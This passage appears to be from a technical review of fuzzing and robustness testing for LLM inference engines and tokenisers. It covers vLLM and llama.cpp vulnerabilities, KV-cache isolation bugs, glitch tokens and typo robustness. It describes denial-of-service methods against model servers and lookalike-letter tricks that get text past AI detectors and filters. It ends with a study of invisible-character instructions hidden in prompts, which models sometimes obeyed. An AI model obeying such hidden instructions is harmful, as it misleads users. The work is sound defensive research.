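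It's harder to say how fast new flaws are appearing. Crucible estimates about one critical vulnerability in the parser every three months, but its own table lists eleven parser CVEs in three clusters: eight from early 2024, one from July 2025 and two from March 2026. Publication dates can also mislead. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), published in September 2026, records another crash in GGUF reading, but it lists only build b5693 and earlier as affected, and those builds predate both of the 2026 repairs.

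### One parser in many programs

Ollama, LM Studio and GPT4All build on llama.cpp, and the speech recogniser whisper.cpp uses the same underlying library, ggml. The Linux distribution Debian tracks the running-total flaw in two separate packages, ggml and llama.cpp, on its page *CVE-2025-53630*. Many programs ship with their own copy of the parser, so their users have to wait for the developers to add the fix.

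Crucible goes further and says that a single parser flaw is exploitable in all of these tools. This is too strong, because some programs have their own GGUF code. Bleeding Llama was in Ollama's code, and the GGUF flaw that Crucible found was in stable-diffusion.cpp's own reader. Such programs may lack some of llama.cpp's flaws, but they can have others that updating llama.cpp won't fix.

### Reading the code instead

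Crucible presents the incomplete repairs as the strongest argument for continuous fuzzing over manual auditing. Fuzzing is useful after a repair because a mutation that gives a tensor enormous dimensions tests all three calculations at once, whichever one the last patch changed. But Crucible also says that skilled teams found the Talos flaws and other serious ones through manual audits, so the history supports manual auditing at least as strongly.

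*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes ten flaws that Cyera found by auditing llama.cpp. The audit focused on three places where one piece of code relies on another: the interface for Android apps, the web server and the reading of GGUF metadata.

Averlon's *CVE-2026-43629* describes a flaw in the code that restores a saved KV cache from a file. The code multiplies a count from the file without checking for overflow. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs write access to the folder where the server keeps these files. The record lists b9058 as the last affected build, but Tokarev and Itach found the flaw unpatched in b9445 on 1 June 2026, so a scanner that relies on the record would miss it in that later build.

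The audit also found several use-after-free flaws, in which one part of a program keeps using memory that another part has already released. These usually involve threads, which are sequences of steps that a program runs at the same time. Tokarev and Itach first worked out how the program loads, uses and unloads a model on a single thread. They then split the steps between two threads, drew both on a parallel timeline and looked for moments when one thread could release memory that the other still needed. Many such orderings can't happen in practice, so they checked each one against the code and wrote tests for the ones that could.

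One flaw found this way involves an option that makes the server unload its model after a period without requests. A worker thread checks that the model is loaded and then starts reading a long request. If the main thread unloads the model in the meantime, the worker looks up tokens in a vocabulary that is no longer in memory. AddressSanitizer confirmed the error. The flaw affects only servers with this option turned on, and it dates from December 2025, when the developers added the option.

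A GGUF fuzzer would be unlikely to find this flaw, because the failure depends on timing and can occur when both the model file and the request are valid. In an earlier conference talk on fuzzing JavaScript engines, Groß and Smith listed concurrency bugs like this one among those that "remain hard to find through fuzzing".

The llama.cpp developers closed several of Cyera's reports without fixing the flaws, and five of the ten flaws were still present on 1 June 2026, so Cyera published its own patches.

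AI models can now do much of this reading. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) includes a serious bug that AI found in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had already fuzzed extensively. One example can't show how the two methods compare overall, but Google runs both on the same program and has counted the results.

In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, written for Google's Project Zero security research team, Groß (2026) compares how many vulnerabilities Fuzzilli and BigSleep found in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep is an AI system that reads new code changes and writes a test case for each bug it finds. From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37.

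The result depends heavily on how reports are counted. BigSleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli filed 316, but many of BigSleep's concerned configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli had more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, 178 compared with 95, but these counts included duplicates and reports that needed no action. A single bug can crash a program in slightly different places, and the tracking system may record it as several bugs. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities that had led to at least one fix and weren't marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. The comparison doesn't cover cost, because Google hasn't tuned either system to find bugs cheaply.

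The two tools overlapped in 25% of the specific bugs they reported. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that once one tool has reported a bug and the developers have fixed it, the other tool can no longer find it. Fuzzilli usually starts testing new code within hours, while BigSleep runs once a day, so either could easily reach the code after a bug has been fixed. Project Zero therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and estimated that both approaches could have found about 60% of them.

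Even by the higher estimate, only one of the approaches could have found around two in five of the vulnerabilities, and Groß recommends using both. The balance could be different for llama.cpp, though it's hard to guess in which direction. Its fuzzers are much less developed than Fuzzilli, but fuzzing has also had far less time to find the easy bugs.

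## What do malformed and overlapping requests do to a model server?

A public model server has to accept requests from strangers, even if the company running it refuses to load their model files. A malformed request can crash or hang the server, which people notice quickly. Valid requests that arrive close together can also interfere with each other, and may cause a very slow reply or a wrong answer with no error message. Researchers have only recently started to fuzz for this interference.

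### Malformed schemas and tool descriptions

Several known flaws in how vLLM handles requests involve structured output. A caller can send a JSON schema, which lists the fields the reply must contain and the type of each, such as text or a number. vLLM passes the schema to a library such as xgrammar, which determines the tokens the model may use at each point in the reply.

A single misspelt type in a schema could stop the whole vLLM engine. Miggo, a security company, traces this flaw (CVE-2025-48942) to two mistakes in vLLM. The engine checked each schema before passing it to the xgrammar library, but the check let some invalid schemas through. When xgrammar reached the misspelt type, it reported the error to vLLM by raising an exception. vLLM had no code to catch the exception, and an uncaught exception ends the program.

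The developers fixed this in version 0.9.0 by having xgrammar parse the schema during the check. If parsing fails, vLLM catches the exception and can reject the request or try another method. The sender gets an error message, and other users' requests continue.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-48943* (2025) reports that the server also crashed when a caller sent an invalid regular expression (a search pattern) instead of a schema. A third flaw, CVE-2025-48944, is in how vLLM handles tools. A caller who offers the model a tool has to describe the tool's arguments in a schema with types and patterns, and according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2023* (2026), vLLM used those types and patterns without checking them. One bad request stopped the worker (the process that runs the model), and other people's requests failed until somebody restarted it. The person who reported the flaw tried to use it to run their own code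 and couldn't, so the known harm is downtime.

All three flaws affect versions from 0.8.0 up to, but not including, 0.9.0, so the same change to the engine may well have introduced them. A fairly simple fuzzer could have found them by starting from a valid schema, damaging one field at a time, much as Crucible does with model files, and using Miller's oracle to detect crashes and hangs.

### Valid patterns that take too long

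A valid regular expression can still hang the server. Libraries for structured output usually compile the expression into a state machine, a table in which each state records the relevant information about the text so far. Some short expressions need enormous tables. If the machine has to track one yes-or-no fact about each of the last *n* characters, it needs 2ⁿ states, one for each combination. That is 1,024 states for 10 characters and over a billion for 30.

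GitLab's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) describes how vLLM passed callers' patterns to two such libraries, xgrammar and outlines, without a time limit on compiling them. For outlines, vLLM first rejected patterns with certain problematic features, but this check did not limit the number of states. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.24.0.

GitLab's explanation, an explosion in the number of states, may be slightly wrong, because its example pattern needs only a few states. That pattern is a standard example of a different problem, backtracking, in which a program tries exponentially many ways of dividing the same text between the parts of a pattern. A time limit addresses both problems without anyone having to predict which patterns will be slow.

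The fix missed a third library, lm-format-enforcer. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) lists this as a "missed sibling" of the earlier flaw. The developers had by then written a function that compiles patterns with a time limit, but the code for lm-format-enforcer didn't use it until version 0.26.0. An operator who used that library and had upgraded to version 0.24.0 was still exposed. The repairs to llama.cpp's memory calculations were similarly piecemeal. Running the same slow patterns against every library that vLLM supports would probably have caught the omission.

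### Chat templates from the caller

vLLM also let callers supply their own chat template. Templates are small programs in a language called Jinja, which has loops. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* explains that a hostile template could use up the server's processor time or memory (CVE-2025-61620). It doesn't take much code to do this, since three loops of 10,000 steps, one inside another, make a trillion steps.

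An operator couldn't solve the problem by blocking the template field, because a caller could also put the template in a second field meant for extra template arguments. vLLM merged these arguments with its own settings, and the caller's values replaced the server's. The developers fixed this in version 0.11.0.

The extra arguments could still override other settings. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026) describes one that made the server tokenise the text earlier than it should (CVE-2025-62426). vLLM's web server handles all its connections in a single loop, and tokenising at that point blocked the loop, so a long enough text made all other users wait until it finished. Version 0.11.1 fixed that too.

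A fuzzer with a time limit would detect either flaw, but only if its seeds include these fields. Ordinary chat requests rarely use them, so a fuzzer seeded with recorded customer traffic would probably miss both flaws.

### What 929 bugs looked like

Security advisories only cover bugs that somebody recognised as a security problem. Liu and colleagues studied a broader set of 929 bugs in inference engines. They took the bug reports that developers had closed by 1 December 2024 for llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM, drew a random sample for each engine and removed reports that weren't about engine bugs. Two of the researchers developed the categories on half of the bugs and then classified the other half independently. They agreed almost completely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for causes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

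They found six kinds of symptom:

| Symptom | All stages | While serving requests |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 363 |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 121 |
| Feature failure | 107 | 93 |
| Abnormal performance | 53 | 53 |
| Hang | 35 | 30 |
| Silent error | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 932 | 664 |

The total is slightly over 929 because some bugs had more than one symptom. The finding that over 35% of bugs aren't crashes comes from the first column, which includes failures while installing the engine or converting a model. Nearly all installation bugs are crashes. The second column is more relevant to someone testing a running server, and 301 of its 664 symptoms (45%) aren't crashes.

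Liu and colleagues also identified 28 root causes, in five groups. Mistakes in the engine's own functions account for 41% of cases, incompatible hardware or software for 29%, and configuration for 23%. Resource management and input/output handling account for about 4% each. Failures to parse a request caused only 10 bugs, but the people who report bugs are mostly ordinary users, who don't send malformed requests on purpose.

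Concurrency, or the handling of several jobs at once, caused 39 of the bugs. In one case, llama.cpp stored a value used for choosing tokens in a variable shared by all its workers, so they overwrote each other's values. The true share is probably higher, because bugs that depend on timing are hard to reproduce, and reports that nobody can reproduce are less likely to be included in a study like this.

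Bugs that only affect the output can take a long time to track down. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in vLLM that lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on a standard test. The replies were fluent and the server reported no errors. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that vLLM was misapplying a feature that limits how far back in the text the model looks.

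### How one request can damage another

Overlapping requests are risky mainly because they share memory. An engine such as vLLM reserves one large region of memory on the graphics processor (GPU) for the KV cache and divides it into blocks of equal size. It keeps a table of each request's blocks, and when a request finishes, the engine reassigns its blocks to other requests. If two requests begin with the same words, they can share the blocks for those words, and neither should write to the shared blocks.

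The engine has to do all this bookkeeping itself, and it sometimes gets it wrong. Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KVGuard*, collected 29 such bugs that the developers of vLLM and SGLang had already fixed. Three of them show how different the mistakes can be:

- **Writing to a shared block.** Two requests both begin "It is". The engine moves one request's writing position back too far, so its next word overwrites "is" in the shared block. The other request, and any later one with the same opening, then continues from the wrong text.
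- **Releasing a block too early.** The engine keeps the block for "It is" so that later requests can reuse it, but also marks it as free and gives it to somebody else. The next request that begins "It is" gets the other person's cached text.
- **Reading a block that nobody has filled.** The engine moves some cached text to ordinary memory to save space. When it needs the text again, it restores only part of it but treats the rest as restored too. The model then continues from whatever the unfilled block held before.

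AddressSanitizer and NVIDIA's equivalent for graphics processors can't detect when one customer's request reads another customer's block of the KV cache. The server reserves the whole cache as a single region, so the tools treat any read inside it as valid.

KVGuard, Cheong and colleagues' checker, keeps its own record of which requests may read or write each block and which entries the engine has filled. It compares the engine's actions with this record and can stop at the first violation, which may come long before anyone sees a wrong answer. In their tests, it detected all 29 known bugs and found 8 new ones, 3 in vLLM and 5 in SGLang, with no false alarms. They intend it for development rather than live servers. It slowed vLLM's output by 1–4% on a model with 14 billion parameters, but on one with 1 billion, the time per token rose to as much as 3.67 times normal.

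A checker like this needs something to trigger the bugs, and most of the 29 appear only with an unusual combination of features and timing. A fuzzer that sends one request at a time would rarely produce that combination.

### Fuzzing with timed requests

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) presented GRIEF, a fuzzer that tests model servers with sequences of requests. Each request is valid by itself. The fuzzer varies when the requests arrive, which of them overlap and what they have in common.

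GRIEF's seeds are traces, lists of events with a time for each. The events are sending a request, cancelling it, disconnecting and waiting. A simple invented trace might look like this:

1. At 0 milliseconds, send request A, with prompt 1.
2. At 5 milliseconds, send request B, with prompt 2, which has the same opening as prompt 1.
3. At 40 milliseconds, cancel request A.
4. At 45 milliseconds, send request C, with prompt 1 again.

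Each request has one label for itself and another for its "prompt family", a group of requests with exactly the same text. Here A and C belong to one family, so with random sampling turned off they should get the same reply, however busy the server is. The labels also let GRIEF rerun a prompt under different conditions and rule out a change in the prompt as the cause of any change in the reply.

GRIEF changes traces in three ways. Timing mutations move events, for example by cancelling A before B arrives. Event mutations add, remove or alter events, so C might disconnect halfway through its reply. Splicing joins pieces of different traces, and GRIEF then adjusts the times and renames the requests so the result still makes sense. Some splices are deliberate, such as lining up a trace that fills the cache with the busiest moments of another.

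GRIEF monitors reply times, failed requests, memory use and, where the engine reports them, events in the KV cache, because code coverage wouldn't show whether two requests collided. It keeps the traces that put the server under unusual pressure or make it behave oddly, and mutates them further.

GRIEF's first oracle checks for visible problems after each trace, such as a timeout, a badly delayed reply, corrupted text or cache memory the server never recovers. GRIEF treats these only as suspicions, since a busy server is sometimes slow anyway, and then replays the trace under controlled conditions. If the engine reports cache events, GRIEF can also look for blocks that ended up with the wrong request, and it reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two thirds of the reruns.

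### Rounding or a real bug

Comparing replies is hard because model servers can answer the same request differently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this happens even at temperature 0, the setting that turns random sampling off. One cause is that the size of a batch can change the order in which the engine adds numbers. This produces small rounding differences, which can tip a near tie between possible next tokens.

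GRIEF therefore looks at how close the choice was:

1. It finds the first token at which the original reply and the replay differ. If there is none, it drops the case.
2. At that position, it takes the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) that the model gave to both tokens in the replay.
3. It subtracts the original token's log-probability from the replay token's. The result, Δ, is 0 for an exact tie and grows as the original token becomes less likely.
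4. If the original token is among the *N* most likely and Δ is below a threshold ε, GRIEF puts the difference down to rounding. Otherwise it reports a bug.

Suppose *N* = 5 and ε = 0.1, and the shop's chatbot first answers "The parcel…" but answers "Your parcel…" in the replay. The model gives "Your" a probability of 0.41 in the replay and "The" 0.39. Their natural logarithms are −0.892 and −0.942, so Δ is 0.05. "The" is the second most likely token and Δ is below 0.1, so GRIEF drops the case.

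Suppose the chatbot originally said that the parcel would arrive on Monday, and the replay says Friday. In the replay, "Friday" had a probability of 0.95 and "Monday" 0.001. The logarithms are −0.051 and −6.908, so Δ is about 6.86. Rounding is very unlikely to change the answer when one word is 950 times as probable as the other, so GRIEF reports a bug.

Zhao and colleagues call the rule conservative, and it will miss some real bugs. If stale cache data disturbs the model only slightly, the first visible effect may well be a switch between two almost equally likely words, which GRIEF would classify as rounding error.

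Rounding can cause errors that users notice and complain about. Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang and attributed about 19% to limited numerical precision, with no mistake in the logic.

Ekka, the diagnostic tool that Gu and colleagues built, uses much more evidence than a single token. It compares the engine's internal numbers with those of a slower, trusted reference program, and divides the engine's error by the reference's own rounding error. If the reference is off by 0.02 and the engine by 0.03, the ratio is 1.5, which rounding could easily explain. If the engine is off by 0.6, the ratio is 30. Ekka looks for the first component at which the ratio goes up and stays up. Its first diagnosis was right in 80% of the cases they tested. The method is meant for errors in the model's calculations, though, and may not work for bugs that depend on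 other users' requests.

### Wrong answers and a disputed CVE

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of vLLM and SGLang. They claim 15 findings, but their table lists only 13:

| Kind of failure | Findings | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 7 | 7 |
| Abnormal performance | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10 |

They then studied one finding of each kind in detail. The most alarming is a vLLM flaw that seems to let one customer's request change the answer to another's. They gave the model Qwen3-8B school maths problems with known answers and ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the flaw, repeating each condition ten times.

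In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits, then twice as many, then 15 more, and the model has to give the total. The model correctly answered 87 when it processed this problem alone. When it processed the trigger request at the same time, it left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten runs. In another problem, it gave 3,200 instead of 1,240 before doing any working, then worked out the right number. The server reported no errors, and a normal request running at the same time did not cause these mistakes.

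The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-7141, but the record now marks it as disputed. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the proposed patch did not fix the problem, and a third party has suggested that the cause could be harmless rounding. Requests that arrive together end up in different batches, so the engine runs slightly different calculations and the answers diverge.

The published evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the trigger request with two different texts, including a long string of digits, and the victim's wrong answer stayed exactly the same. They conclude that the attacker can't control what the victim sees. But if the victim were reading the attacker's cached text, changing that text should normally have changed the answer. If batching is the cause, only the size and timing of the requests would matter, not their content.

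The outfit example suggests the same thing. The right and wrong replies are identical until one uses "times" and the other "multiplied", and the arithmetic goes wrong only later. Those two words could easily have had nearly equal probabilities, in which case GRIEF's own rule would class the difference as rounding. The example doesn't include the probabilities, so it's impossible to tell.

Some evidence also counts against the rounding explanation. The normal request caused no errors, although it may just have produced different batches from the trigger request. The paper also lists all seven findings of this kind as confirmed by the engines' developers. A stale block might also contain something left over from before the trigger request, in which case changing the trigger's text would have no effect. Rounding still seems somewhat more likely for this flaw, but the question is far from settled.

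The CVE number doesn't help much. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, shows that the number came from VulDB, a similar database that accepts reports from its users. The original report, VulDB's *Submit #801297* (2026), went further than the paper, warning that one user's conversation could appear word for word in another user's reply. The experiment with different trigger texts doesn't support that warning.

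Two fairly simple tests would help. The first is to rerun the requests with the vLLM setting that makes results independent of batching. If the wrong answers still appear, ordinary batching isn't the cause. The second is to run the same requests under KVGuard, which checks for reads of uninitialized memory like the one the CVE describes. Whatever the outcome, the general danger is real, because in several of the 29 older bugs in KVGuard's collection, requests overwrote or read each other's cached text.

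### A server that stays up but stops replying

The second case study is about speed, and its measurements are less open to dispute. Zhao and colleagues had eight simulated clients continually send requests to a vLLM server and measured how long each waited for the first token of a reply. The median wait was 12.1 milliseconds over 3,618 requests. A ninth client then started sending an unusual but permitted kind of request, one at a time.

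Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the customers' requests received a first token. The median wait for those 16 was 18.8 seconds, roughly 1,550 times as long as before. (Elsewhere the paper says 1,361 times, which doesn't match these medians.) The median understates the problem because it excludes requests that never got a reply. When the ninth client stopped, the median wait went back to 12.2 milliseconds.

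The customers were waiting on a shared loop, not simply queuing behind a long job. The loop runs on the server's ordinary processor (CPU) and sends work to the graphics processor for all requests. The unusual request added a lot of work to each turn of the loop, and the operating system kept interrupting the loop to run other things. While the loop was paused, no request moved forward, and the graphics processor sat idle for some of the time. The engine's rules for sharing capacity fairly couldn't help, because the loop has to be running to apply them.

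This kind of attack would get past some common defences. The server didn't crash or report an error, so basic monitoring might not detect a problem. The attacker ran only one request at a time, so a limit on simultaneous requests wouldn't have stopped the attack. Limiting the settings callers can choose, or the total work one request can require, seems more promising.

It's less clear how bad the attack would be on a typical commercial server. Most of the tests, including this one, used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters, because it is fast enough to run many traces. Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes the result more worrying, since a tiny model on a powerful graphics processor had plenty of capacity to spare. But extra CPU work also causes a larger relative slowdown with a tiny model, because there is so little other work to do. KVGuard's overhead, also largely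 from CPU work, nearly vanished when Cheong and colleagues moved from a 1-billion-parameter model to one with 14 billion. A larger model might therefore slow down less in relative terms, though a near-total standstill would be serious at almost any size.

### A crash from valid requests

The third case study is a crash in SGLang, which GRIEF found after about two minutes and fewer than 200 traces. It involves LoRA adapters, small sets of extra numbers that adapt a shared model to a particular task or customer. A server can hold several adapters and switch between them, but can use only a limited number in the same batch.

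SGLang's scheduler keeps a list of the adapters in use, and a separate component loads them. GRIEF found a 53-event trace that fills most of the cache, mixes long and short prompts, and sends requests for the plain model and two adapters in quick succession. The server can handle each of these conditions separately, but together they briefly put the scheduler's list out of sync with the adapters actually loaded, and the scheduler builds a batch that exceeds the limit. An internal check then detects the error and stops the whole process.

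The crash comes some time after the requests that cause it. The server's log just before the crash shows mostly normal work and successful replies, so a developer with only the log would probably suspect the wrong request. GRIEF saves every event with its timing, and replaying the trace crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds. The same approach would be well suited to the flaw Cyera reported in llama.cpp's server, where one thread unloads a model that another is still using.

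It's hard to tell how much GRIEF's more elaborate parts contribute to this success, because Zhao and colleagues don't compare it with a simple program that sends random bursts of valid requests. A crash that turns up within 200 traces might not need much guidance to find. Developers who can't set up GRIEF could reasonably start with the simple program.

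## What happens when the model itself receives odd or damaged text?

Language models cope fairly well with most odd text, such as questions containing typing errors or stray invisible characters, though their answers become less accurate. More serious failures come from vocabulary entries that the model never learned properly, and from text that the tokeniser wrongly treats as one of the system's own control markers. A tester needs to know which component failed, because retraining the model won't repair a tokeniser that produces the wrong tokens.

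### How a token can go unlearned

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most common pair of neighbouring units. At first the units are single bytes, which are single characters in English text. Suppose the tokeniser's training text is "the then them this". The most common pair is "t" and "h", which occurs four times, so the first merge rule joins them into "th". The most common pair is now "th" and "e", which occurs three times, so the second rule joins them into "the". The tokeniser applies its rules to new text in the same order. With only these two rules, it would split "theme" into "the", "m" and "e". Real vocabularies are much larger. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320.

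For each token, the model has a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts when the token appears. The model isn't given the token's spelling, so it has to learn both spelling and meaning from the training texts that contain the token. If almost no texts contain it, the embedding stays close to meaningless.

A token built from common pairs can still be rare in training, because developers usually build the tokeniser separately, from a smaller and often different collection of text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several such tokens to their origins. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "TheNitrome", which the tokeniser created as a step towards the username "TheNitromeFan". When the full name appears, the tokeniser merges it into a single token, so the fragment rarely appears on its own. In the programming model StarCoder2, several tokens for Swiss German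 dialects came from a single file of answers to a word game. Land and Bartolo found that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1–1% of a vocabulary.

### Testing a whole vocabulary

A model's vocabulary is finite, so a tester can check every token in it, though not every possible prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tasks, and found 7,895 across seven models, including GPT-4. When they asked an older OpenAI model about "TheNitrome", it wrote about curry, but when they asked about "The Nitrome", it correctly described a game studio.

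In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the same three tasks on ten newer models with random sampling turned off. This takes about 385,000 short prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, which failed at least one task on 17.17% of its vocabulary. Qwen3.8-27B failed on 11.86%. For example, when the name "fortawesome" was written with a space, the model described an icon library. Without the space, the name was a single glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts.

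These percentages depend heavily on the definition. A model that can't repeat a word has probably failed to recognise it, but a model that miscounts the letters may know the word perfectly well. Tang and colleagues also give counts under stricter definitions, which work out as follows:

| Model | Fails to repeat | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
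| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

Across all ten models, 55% of the glitch tokens failed the repetition task and 22% failed only the counting task. To defend the counting task, Tang and colleagues argue that the failures are mostly specific to particular tokens, since models count correctly for at least 80% of each vocabulary. But models are bad at counting letters in general. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B was right only 66.5% of the time when asked how often a certain letter occurs in tokens of five to ten characters. A general weakness that gets worse with long or unusual tokens would produce the same pattern.

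Even for repetition, two 2024 studies of Llama 2 produced very different counts. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked the chat version to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and counted 6,425 failures. They counted any inexact reply as a failure, which may include replies that merely dropped a space. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used the embeddings to pick out the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, then counted a token only if the model gave it less than a 1% chance of coming next, even after prompts designed to make repetition easy. The number of tokens a model has never learned is therefore probably much smaller than the three-task figures suggest.

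Glitch tokens are also fairly rare in ordinary text. Only 1.9% of the questions in four standard tests contained one. The share was higher in the programming test, at 7.6%, probably because code contains many run-together names.

### Repairing glitch tokens

Tang and colleagues tried to repair glitch tokens by deleting the merge rules that create them, so that the model would receive smaller pieces it could process correctly. This made things worse overall. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fixed about 8,100 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 normal ones, raising the share of failing tokens from 17.17% to 18.91%.

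The damage occurs because the tokeniser builds longer tokens from shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokeniser also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which is a normal token. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokeniser splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, which the model fails to handle.

GlitchPatch leaves the merge rules alone and replaces glitch tokens after the tokeniser has finished:

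1. It looks for every way to write the glitch token's text using only normal tokens.
2. It ranks these by how often the pieces, and pairs of neighbouring pieces, fail in short tests.
3. It tries up to eight of the best candidates in full prompts and picks the one that works best.
4. It checks that choice with new prompts and, if it passes, adds the replacement to a table.

When a glitch token appears in a request, GlitchPatch replaces it with the pieces from the table. "Infrastructure" is safe because the tokeniser has already assembled it by then. The method fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average across the ten models, compared with 70.73% for the best earlier method, which adds trained parts to the model. When only repetition failures counted as glitches, GlitchPatch fixed 82.2%, so the result doesn't depend much on the counting task.

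The repair also helped with more realistic tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models, then had the models answer questions about things with those names, copy sentences containing them, and work with code that used them as names. The repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. The text was identical before and after, so the original tokens must have caused many of the errors. In three models, the repair also reduced the rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests containing a glitch token from 23.4% to 6.1%.

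About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens are so short that no combination of normal tokens can replace them. The table also works for only one version of a model, and rebuilding it takes 20 minutes to about two hours on eight graphics processors.

### The same text in different pieces

GlitchPatch relies on models being able to read text in pieces that the tokeniser does not normally produce. Zheng and colleagues tested this ability on 20 benchmarks by splitting the prompts at random or into single characters, without changing the text. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

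Unusual token splits sometimes even improve accuracy. Llama's tokeniser groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

This tolerance seems to come from instruction tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to answer requests. Models without this training appear to treat oddly split text as misspelt and imitate the misspellings until their output becomes nonsense. Instruction-tuned models also seem to detect the misspellings, but they have learned to answer fluently anyway.

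Results in English may understate the problem, however. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its normal performance on average, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Performance fell most in languages whose words the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces.

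These are failures of the model, since the pieces spell out the right text. An ordinary user can't cause them directly, because the tokeniser always splits the same text in the same way. A tester therefore needs an engine that accepts token numbers instead of text.

### Typing errors and lookalike letters

Typing errors change the text itself, and the tokeniser usually splits a misspelt word into smaller pieces. This is correct behaviour, so any resulting error again comes from the model. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages, using a program that imitates real typing mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two letters typed with different hands. The program left numbers intact so that the right answers stayed the same.

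The harm depended mostly on the task. With one error for every ten words, Qwen models did about as well as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their score on a reading test fell from over 50 to around 45. Their score on school maths problems fell from about 40 to 27, but only with seven errors for every ten words, a rate few people would reach. Models coped better with realistic errors than with random ones, so a fuzzer that changes characters at random probably exaggerates the effect of real typing errors.

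A model's accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to how well it handles errors. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user wants. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean text, but typing errors reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced Qwen2.5-7B's. The study also reports that converting the text to lower case had exactly no effect on any of the 28 most capable models. This suggests that the test sentences were already in lower case, in which case the result does not show whether capitalization affects the models.

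Lookalike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", can be a bigger problem for filters than for the models behind them. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found "relatively good robustness" to them in English, with an average drop of 0.11. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a program that detects AI-written text caught every sample at first, but only 59% after the experimenters replaced a fifth of the letters. Replacing about 15 letters per text was enough to get 13% of samples past it. The danger for a chatbot is that a filter may no longer recognise a request that the model can still read. A tester should therefore send each altered message to the filter and the model separately. (Random changes can also weaken a model's refusals, which is a different problem from misreading.)

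### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many characters that normally don't show on screen. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 likely candidates in a terminal, a document and a spreadsheet file, and kept 130 as invisible.

*TokSuite* found that scattering such characters through a text caused no loss in Chinese but an average drop of 0.24 in Farsi. Farsi writers use some of these characters to control how letters join, so a misplaced one can change how a word is written and where the tokeniser splits it.

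Invisible characters can also spell out a hidden message. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in trivia questions, telling the model to give a different answer from the one to the visible question. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all now fairly old, obeyed the hidden text at most 1.1% of the time with no tools and no hint that it was there, and up to 11% of the time with a tool for running code but no hint. With both the tool and decoding instructions in the system prompt, the most susceptible models obeyed almost every time, typically by writing a short program to decode the message.

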